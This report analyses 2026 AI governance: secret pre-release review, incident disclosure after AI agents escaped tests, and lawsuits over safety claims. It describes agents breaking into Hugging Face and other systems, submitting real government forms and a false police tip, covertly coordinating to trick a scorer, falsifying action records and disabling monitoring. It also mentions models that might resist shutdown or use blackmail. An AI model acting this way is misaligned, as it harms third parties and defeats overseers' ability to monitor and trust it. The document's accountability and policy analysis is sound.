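The White House invited companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to review a draft of the voluntary framework in early August. It finalised the framework at about the same time but decided not to publish it.

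### Informal licensing and the case for secrecy

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps add up to a licensing regime, in which the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it, without a law from Congress that sets out how. The centre is a progressive think tank that often criticises Trump, but some of his allies had similar worries. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to his administration, had already called the handling of Mythos "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the June order as "voluntary in form".

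The export controls did not legally contradict the order, because the order's disclaimer limits only what its own section authorises, and the Commerce Department was using a different power. But a company that has just seen a competitor lose its main products for nearly three weeks will probably take the next voluntary request more seriously. The centre thinks this is why OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. That is plausible, but OpenAI said only that the government had asked, and the company may have had other reasons to agree.

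The centre accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it objects that, without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether the action was meant to protect the country or to punish Anthropic. The administration was already in a legal fight with the company, which the Pentagon had labelled a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models.

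The NSA has good reason to keep the benchmark itself secret. If it published the test questions, developers could train their models on them, which would make the scores meaningless. Foreign attackers might also learn from the questions which weaknesses the United States worries about most. Companies are more likely to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the government to keep its details confidential, and the order calls for such protections.

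The order classifies the benchmark but does not require the rest of the framework to be classified. De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay secret, and points to export rules for encryption, under which the government published which key lengths required permission but classified its assessment methods. For AI, the government could publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review. It could also explain what happens when the 30 days run out, how a company can appeal, and how it chose the roughly 100 organisations that get early access.

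Secrecy also makes companies' statements harder to judge. De Mooy expects that the government could encourage companies to take part by letting them say their models had completed the review. Customers might well take this as a sign that a model was safe. But the review could have found serious problems that the company did not fix, and outsiders could not check because neither the standard nor the result is public.

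### China's compulsory filing

China requires companies to get approval for some AI services before release, a requirement that the American order says it does not create. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the process. In practice the filing works much like a licence, because the company cannot lawfully offer the service to the public without it.

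A Chinese developer therefore knows before it launches a chatbot that it has to file, whereas an American developer may not know whether its model will be covered until the NSA has tested it. But the Chinese rules are largely about content. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid discrimination, false information and material that undermines state power. A chatbot could comply even if no one had measured how well it can hack. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they would not cover a test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

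## The agent incidents of 2026: what companies disclosed, when and to whom

Between April and August 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly strayed from their assigned tasks and acted on other people's systems. They broke into Hugging Face and several other organisations, submitted visa applications to the US State Department and sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The affected organisations could not easily tell that an AI developer was responsible, so they mostly depended on the developers to tell them. Once a company's leaders understood what had happened, they usually told those affected within days. Most of the delay came earlier, before anyone had looked at the evidence or recognised its importance.

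### When the companies found out

Hugging Face itself detected the attack on its systems and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had obtained any of OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an internal alert on 19 July led its staff to files in which its agents had stored Hugging Face credentials. The two companies compared evidence on 20 July and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

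Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the attack only after the FBI had heard about it. OpenAI said it, too, had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, and it found that its models had hacked three organisations, according to Inquirer's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 orgs during tests*. In October Anthropic disclosed more incidents. One model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it submitted the real form on the State Department's website. It did this 20 times, once in May and 19 times in August. The department processed none of the applications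 and said that the model had not compromised its systems.

| Incident | When it happened | Company found it | Affected party told | Company told the public | Event to public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days from the start |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations | From April | Late July | Late July at the earliest; Anthropic reached two of the three | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
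| Anthropic's model submits visa applications | May and August | By 8 October | 8 October | 9 October | 4 to 5 months for the first |
| Anthropic's model sends a false police tip | July | Late September | Early October | 9 October | 10 to 14 weeks |

Of the affected parties in the table, only Hugging Face is known to have noticed its incident before the developer did. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack with its agents and another day to tell the public. Anthropic took at least seven weeks to find the police tip, then told the police within about two weeks. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip.

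Existing reporting deadlines run only from when a company learns of an incident, so they would not have shortened the longest delays. If the EU code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches had applied to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report it, two weeks after the attack began.

Anthropic found its incidents by searching for them, and a company that never searched would have had less to disclose. The number of incidents a company reports is therefore a poor measure of how careless it is. Outsiders also had trouble checking Anthropic's account. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) noted that the company's public report of 9 October did not name the systems affected. A State Department official supplied the details of the visa applications. Anthropic may have wanted to protect the organisations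 involved, but organisations that are not named cannot easily dispute its account in public.

### Incidents that outsiders made public

OpenAI disclosed some incidents only after somebody else had reported them. In September, Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and that the company had failed to disclose it. OpenAI confirmed the takeover after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks. If so, at least part of the delay came after people at OpenAI knew.

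Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site from 13 May, almost two months before the main attack. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, researchers who reviewed the evidence stressed that it did not show a successful breach at that time. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the new findings.

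OpenAI's August report said that an agent had used an exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May to look for a file. The researchers thought the agent's probing of the site went beyond what the report described. Both could be right, because the report may have disclosed the incident but not everything that happened during it. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would not have known that the agent might have been testing the site for weaknesses.

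### What OpenAI's staff knew before July

OpenAI's report also shows that its staff had seen several signs of trouble before the attack:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Security staff investigated an alert and traced it to agents in a hacking test; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
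| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service, and shut the service down |
| 6 July | OpenAI told the service's developer, JFrog, about a flaw in its software |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |

The attack on Hugging Face began four days after the tests resumed. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood how significant the agents' communication was, although the responders on 27 June had identified the message board. It conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

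This makes it harder to decide when a company has discovered an incident. The reporting period could start when the first engineer sees something odd, when a security team confirms it or when an executive understands what it means. Counting only the executive's knowledge would let a company delay its deadline by keeping executives uninformed, while counting any engineer's suspicion might require it to report thousands of false alarms. Legislators could instead start the period when the staff responsible for incidents have enough evidence to investigate. Under that rule, the period for OpenAI's internal incident would probably have started on 27 June, before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

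The New York Times reported on 29 September that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models appropriately during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the report as carried by DT Next, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols in response.

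The Times had seen the messages, so there is good evidence that the warning reached executives. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but that it recognised "a need to move faster".

After OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that the dismissals had made colleagues more afraid to speak and unsure what they could say or share with outside experts. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The letter gives only the dismissed employees' side, and they acknowledged that other versions of events were circulating. If they are right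 about the effect on their colleagues, OpenAI may hear fewer warnings before its next incident.

### What the companies had said about containment

OpenAI's August report describes the tests under the heading "Cybersecurity evaluations like ExploitGym were conducted in a secure environment". ExploitGym is the set of hacking problems that the agents were working on. OpenAI had designed the environment to isolate the agents, but the same report describes how agents defeated its controls. The design alone is therefore not evidence that the environment was secure.

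OpenAI emphasised that the tests did not reflect its products, which have additional safeguards. When it later ran its automatic review system on records from the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. The standard ChatGPT setup could also make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test. These results may reassure ChatGPT's customers, but they also mean that OpenAI had a review system that could have caught the agents and was not using it on them. A regulator who reads that a company has a safeguard should ask whether the safeguard also runs during internal tests.

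In February, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not work independently for long enough to need extra safeguards. Five months later, a different OpenAI model kept up an attack for several days. This shows how quickly such a judgement can become outdated, though it doesn't prove that the judgement about Codex was wrong.

Anthropic said in its July disclosure, quoted by PBS, that developers test models before release "precisely because we don't yet know" what they can do. That is a good reason to test them and also to check that the test is sealed, which Anthropic had not done. A follow-up letter from Representative Casar's office asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a security company involved in the tests, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and who was responsible for reading the network logs. Casar had asked about this in August, but Anthropic's reply did not address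 it.

METR had warned the industry before the Hugging Face attack. After examining internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it concluded that agents used inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing (*Progress Report*, 2026). The companies therefore had reason to think their agents might do something like this, even if they could not have predicted which organisation would be harmed.

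### What METR could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over several visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack.

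METR's investigators interpreted the agents' aims differently from OpenAI. OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to the test problems. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce valid answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it. A company that thinks its agents wanted the answers may respond by protecting the answers better, but if the agents wanted to trick the scorer, the company also has to worry about the systems it uses to supervise them.

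METR also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions in more than 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it saw were small, easily noticed tests, and it found no sign that agents had altered the original source of the transcripts. But regulators and investigators will depend on such records after an incident, so companies need to keep them where agents cannot change them.

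An outside investigation made these findings more credible than OpenAI could have made them alone, but its scope was narrow. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not confirm its claims.

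OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. It acknowledged that it was also under pressure because it relies on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stood by its conclusions.

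The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained in a letter that OpenAI had dictated the terms and given investigators access to data from only one week. The criticism of the terms is fair, but OpenAI provided more data when the investigators pointed out gaps, and it invited them back twice. METR called the arrangement an excellent precedent.

The main danger is that people will treat METR's investigation as a full audit. When Representative Casar asked OpenAI for information, the company pointed him to its own publications and to METR's assessment, according to a second letter from his office. The assessment could help him understand what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. But METR had not examined, as a full audit would have, whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June or whether the company's new controls would work.

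### The reporting rules that followed

President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Force said companies had a national security obligation to report incidents involving their models and remedy the harm. Aydogan reported that the Force's statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

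Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for recommending how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, will design the system through which companies report incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the Force's warning that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but reports that the Force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

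On 17 October, Clayton said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. But MeriTalk (2026) reported from the same interview that the Force was still considering mandatory reporting requirements. A company could reasonably wonder whether it already had a duty to report. It might report incidents anyway, because it had seen the government take a competitor's models off the market in June. But without a written rule, it could not know which incidents to report or how quickly.

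Three federal agencies provided more detail on 16 October: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to Hoefer, their voluntary practices define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

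These definitions cover much more than California's SB 53, under which three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. OpenAI's report describes an agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May, which would probably be a near-miss. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's software service in June would be a control incident, though it had not yet harmed anyone outside the company. If OpenAI had followed such practices at the time, it could have warned the government before the attack on Hugging Face.

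The practices, which are voluntary, also include keeping logs that agents cannot tamper with, and finding the root cause and strengthening controls before restarting a system.

Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), would also keep incident reporting voluntary. It would give NIST a year to create a confidential way for companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers to report AI incidents, and NIST would link reports about the same event. Linking reports would be useful because outsiders discovered several of OpenAI's incidents. Hugging Face could have submitted its evidence in July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and NIST could have matched it with a report from OpenAI.

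The bill is stricter about releases. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. If it failed to do so and didn't correct the violation within a week, it could be fined at least $100,000 a day. These penalties would not apply to hiding an incident. The 21-day rule also would not cover a model that its developer never meant to release, such as the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

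### Whether to protect companies that report

A candid incident report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer points out that this information is valuable to people trying to prevent another incident and to a plaintiff or prosecutor. In October, regulators in Washington and Brussels were already demanding documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. If reporting an incident mainly produces evidence for a lawsuit, a company has a reason to report less or investigate less thoroughly.

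Aviation faced a similar problem. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports.

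NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA discovers the violation another way. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Under a separate FAA programme, airlines and other companies can avoid a fine if they promptly disclose an unintentional violation before the agency learns of it, stop it and agree on a lasting fix.

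If the rules for companies applied to AI, Anthropic might qualify for protection over the visa applications, provided it acted promptly after finding them. It told the State Department about them itself and reported that the activity had stopped. OpenAI would not qualify over the German wiki, which it confirmed only after Reuters had reported it. The attack on Hugging Face would probably be too serious for protection, but the May and June warnings are the kind of near-miss that such a programme is meant to collect.

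Waiving fines for reported incidents encourages companies to report only if hiding an incident is risky. Suppose the fine is 50 whether or not the company reports the incident, and the regulator discovers one in ten hidden incidents. Reporting costs the company 50, while hiding the incident costs it 0.1 × 50 = 5 on average, so it stays silent. If the regulator waives the fine for prompt reports and raises it to 100 for hidden incidents, reporting brings no fine and hiding costs 10 on average. The company then does better by reporting, as long as the resulting lawsuits and bad publicity cost it less than 10.

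No federal AI rule threatened OpenAI with a fine for reporting the German wiki incident, but the company still did not disclose it. It may have worried more about its reputation or its customers. Protection from government fines would not have removed those worries, so a reporting programme also needs confidentiality for near-misses and a credible penalty for concealment. Companies should still tell victims about an incident so that they can protect themselves.

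Aviation's system also protects individuals, which AI companies may need just as much. The OpenAI employees who worried about monitoring could write only to executives who wanted the tests finished. A neutral body could have received the same warning, kept the senders' names private, and compared it with warnings from other companies.

Neither kind of protection helps when nobody has noticed the incident. Pilots usually know when they have flown too low, but Anthropic did not know for months that its models had left their tests. A reporting law would therefore need a deadline for reviewing records as well as one for reporting what they contain. If Anthropic had reviewed every test within 30 days, it could have found its April incident by the end of May, about two months earlier than it did. The review would have to be largely automatic, since 141,000 test runs are too many for people to read,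 but METR used AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI and described the agents as often unreliable.

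## US consumer-protection cases over safety claims

No federal AI law required OpenAI or Anthropic to report the incidents of 2026, but both are subject to general laws against misleading customers and investors. The FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, is investigating both under one of these laws. At least eleven states have sued OpenAI, mostly over its claims that ChatGPT was safe. To win a deception claim, a state has to show that OpenAI said something misleading that mattered to its customers. It doesn't have to show that OpenAI's models could have caused a catastrophe.

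### The tests for deception and unfairness

Congress prohibited deceptive business practices in 1938, and the FTC has used the same test for them since 1983. A company's representation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone believed the claim.

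Factual statements about safeguards are the easiest safety claims to test. In the November complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. Investigators can check such an assurance against the monitoring records. It would be false if agents worked for hours while no person or automated system was watching.

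It may be harder to show that the assurance was material. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals may not care how OpenAI tests unreleased models. But a business that lets an OpenAI agent into its files might choose another supplier if it knew that OpenAI had lost control of similar agents. Florida has also alleged that OpenAI's agents leaked ChatGPT users' images and posted them online, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. If so, ordinary users also had a reason to care how well OpenAI controlled its agents.

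To treat a broken promise about future conduct as deceptive, the FTC would have to show that the company didn't intend to keep it or had no reasonable basis for making it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was "investing significantly more" in its ability to step in when models misbehave, as the Los Angeles Times reported. Budgets and staffing records could show whether that was true. A case over Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause training would be harder, because Anthropic openly dropped it in February 2026. The FTC would need evidence that executives never intended to keep the promise, or that the company kept advertising it after deciding to abandon it.

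General boasts are the hardest claims to challenge. For example, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that the company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity", which no record could prove false. Courts call such praise puffery and assume that reasonable buyers don't rely on it.

The word "safe" can be puffery or a factual claim, depending on where it appears. It means little in an essay about the future of AI, but a parent who sees a chatbot advertised as safe for a ten-year-old may reasonably assume that somebody has checked.

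A company can usually stay silent, unless its silence makes something else it said misleading. A company that publishes what looks like a full list of its safety incidents but leaves out the worst one has probably deceived its readers, whereas publishing no list probably wouldn't deceive them.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even if they involve no false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the FTC has used its powers against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure customers' data.

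The people whose data was on Hugging Face's servers could not have avoided an attack by OpenAI's agents. If the FTC could show that the attack substantially injured them, OpenAI could reply that testing dangerous models benefits everyone. The FTC could then argue that OpenAI would have learned as much from a properly sealed test. But the unfairness test is a poor fit for the catastrophes that worry governments most, because a disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening is hard to call likely, even though that risk may be intolerable.

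### What the FTC wants to know

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed the inquiry at the end of September. On 14 October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for documents or testimony before any lawsuit. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the inquiry concerned possible consumer-protection violations.

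The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. A deception case needs both the marketing materials, which show what a company told its customers, and the incident records, which show what it knew at the time.

The FTC also planned to question top executives and later send demands to third parties, according to the source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Outsiders who have tested a company's models or worked on its incidents could be particularly useful sources because the company does not control their records. By the end of October, the FTC had announced no legal action against either company.

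The FTC can demand information before deciding whether a company broke the law, and it may close an inquiry without bringing a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has commented on one of the issues, suggesting in September that developers should be liable for harm if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks. His suggestion concerns what the companies did rather than what they said, so it points towards an unfairness case as well as a deception case.

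The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on deceptive practices. It seeks an order prohibiting the conduct, and can then seek fines if the company violates the order. In November 2024, for instance, it accused Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well the scanners distinguished weapons from harmless objects. The settlement prohibited such claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but Evolv paid no fine.

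Violating an FTC order can be much more expensive. Facebook accepted one over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. An AI developer under a similar order would have a strong reason to check every later statement about its safeguards. For a developer not yet under an order, most of the financial risk comes from the states.

### What the states say OpenAI promised

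Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. The marketing challenged in the complaint included messages aimed at parents and a campaign that showed the chatbot running a family farm, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*.

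On 28 September, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued. The National Law Review described this as a second suit, but Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* lists it as a motion in the June case. Florida had originally sued over a chatbot, but it added the attacks on Hugging Face and other organisations to its argument.

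Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each attorney general sued in his or her own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*), though some reports describe a single joint suit. Florida's earlier case brings the total to nine. Texas has also sued, and California followed on 16 November.

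| Plaintiff | Safety message it attacks | Orders it wants, besides any money |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | ChatGPT is safe, reliable and suitable for families and teenagers | No false safety advertising; warnings to users; no new models without safeguards that a third party has approved |
| The eight states of 14 October | ChatGPT is safe and appropriate for young people | No misleading safety claims; changes to ChatGPT; limits on self-improving models |
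| Texas | ChatGPT is a reliable and safe tool | An injunction under its deceptive-practices law |
| California | OpenAI tests its models in secure environments and monitors them | Changes to how OpenAI develops and tests models |

The eight states argue that OpenAI built ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it. They allege that this led the chatbot to reinforce delusions, coach people in self-harm and help them plan violence, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reports that the lawsuits also accuse ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice. If the states can prove that OpenAI knew about these problems while it told parents the product was suitable for children, they will have a fairly conventional deception case, similar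 to one over false claims about a medicine or a toy.

OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. In reply to Texas, OpenAI said it had worked with experts to reduce risks and wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* adds that OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental-health experts in late 2025, and that this measurably reduced inappropriate responses in sensitive conversations.

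A judge could decide that these improvements make some of the orders the states want unnecessary. The improvements are a weaker defense against the deception claim, because a better product in 2026 doesn't make an earlier advertisement true. The states could also cite them as evidence that the earlier protections were inadequate. A company usually can't excuse a false statement by pointing out that its competitors made similar ones.

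California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading people about how it controlled its own agents. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. In October the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research that found more capable models were harder to supervise. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta cited both.

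OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The count could include an agent that briefly opened a forbidden web page. Bonta complains that OpenAI has refused to give him details of all the incidents, so neither he nor the public can tell how many were serious.

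### What a state can win

Florida's law allows a fine of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, including those where the company should have known its conduct was deceptive. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. These fines would be small for a company of OpenAI's size unless a court counted many violations. If it counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a violation, Florida could win up to $1 billion, and California could win $250 million from each defendant.

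In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties that California had won in a consumer-protection case against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 for each deceptive communication, so a company that repeats a false safety claim in thousands of advertisements could owe far more than it would for a single violation of SB 53.

The eight states also want orders that have little to do with advertising. One would stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values. No American law imposes such a condition, and Congress has not agreed on a weaker one. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation.

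A judge who found that OpenAI had misled parents could order it to stop misleading them without deciding whether self-improving AI was safe. The broader orders make more sense under public nuisance, which the eight states and California also allege, because that claim concerns danger to the community rather than misleading advertising. Even then, a court would have to decide what counts as showing that a model is aligned, and researchers disagree about that.

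### A private suit over the Hugging Face attack

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in late September. It is suing in its own name rather than for a class of victims, and Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that Hugging Face is not involved. LASST says it can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law because it spent its own staff time and money dealing with the incident.

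LASST's main argument doesn't depend on OpenAI having made a false statement. The group alleges that OpenAI's agents broke California's law against computer hacking, and that OpenAI treated the public unfairly by making others bear the harm from its unsafe decisions. It also alleges that OpenAI switched off the filters that restrict hacking and then failed to supervise the agents carefully. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the group's central claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". LASST wants a court order to stop the agents from hacking again.

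OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). The company has pointed to its technical report on the attack, its slower development and its decision to hold back a model that did not meet its safety standards. These steps are relevant to whether a court needs to order changes, but they don't settle whether OpenAI is legally responsible for a break-in that none of its employees intended. Courts have rarely had to decide that kind of question.

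If LASST wins on that point, companies could face liability for their agents' hacking even if they never made a safety claim. If it loses because it was not a victim, someone the attack harmed directly could still bring the same claim.

### What Anthropic told investors

Securities law also limits what companies can say about safety. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe its main risks in a prospectus. Under a 1933 law, buyers can sue the company if the prospectus contains a material false statement or omits material information that the law required. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. A company can therefore be liable for leaving information out of a prospectus even if it could lawfully have left the same information out of an advertisement.

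Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in the prospectus Anthropic filed in October. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, they include models that could "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that the filing from SpaceX, which owns xAI, had only 38 pages on risk factors. Page count is weak evidence of candour, though, because warning about every conceivable problem also protects a company from lawsuits.

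Some of the warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing are probably more informative about its safety work than its marketing is. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic describes strict guardrails designed to block misuse of its models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also warns in the filing that safeguards may be circumvented, out of date or accidentally disabled, and that it cannot guarantee it will recognise which capabilities to restrict. Both statements can be true, because guardrails designed to block misuse can still fail, but a customer who read only the first would be more confident in them than an investor who read both.

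According to a draft of Anthropic's IPO filing that Reuters reviewed in September, if models recognise that Anthropic is evaluating them, this creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (quoted in Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). If Anthropic later advertised a model as proven safe by its tests, a regulator could use the filing as evidence that the company knew the tests could not prove this.

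The filing seems less alarming than some of what Anthropic's leaders tell the public. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. In the filing, Anthropic warned more generally that AI could act harmfully "at scale without human intervention". The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, to sound like a normal business, the company played down both the danger and its willingness to bear costs for safety.

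This difference would be hard to sue over. Amodei's warning was a forecast, and Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so an investor could hardly claim that the company had hidden the danger. But a regulator can still ask Amodei which version the company uses when deciding whether to release a model.

The draft also described safety work as "resource-intensive" and said Anthropic had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and staff. According to thezvi, the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, but had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Its funds were therefore limited mainly relative to its growth plans. The draft gave no figure for safety spending, although Anthropic had said in September that safety took about 6% of the computing power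 it used for AI research in one sample week in July. Investors and regulators would learn more from a full-year figure that an accountant could check than from several pages of warnings.

Companies can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2019 Facebook paid the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) $100 million to settle a charge that it had told investors someone might misuse its users' data when it knew someone already had. Anthropic avoided this mistake with its agents by citing its recent incidents as examples when it warned that models could gain access to other organisations' systems.

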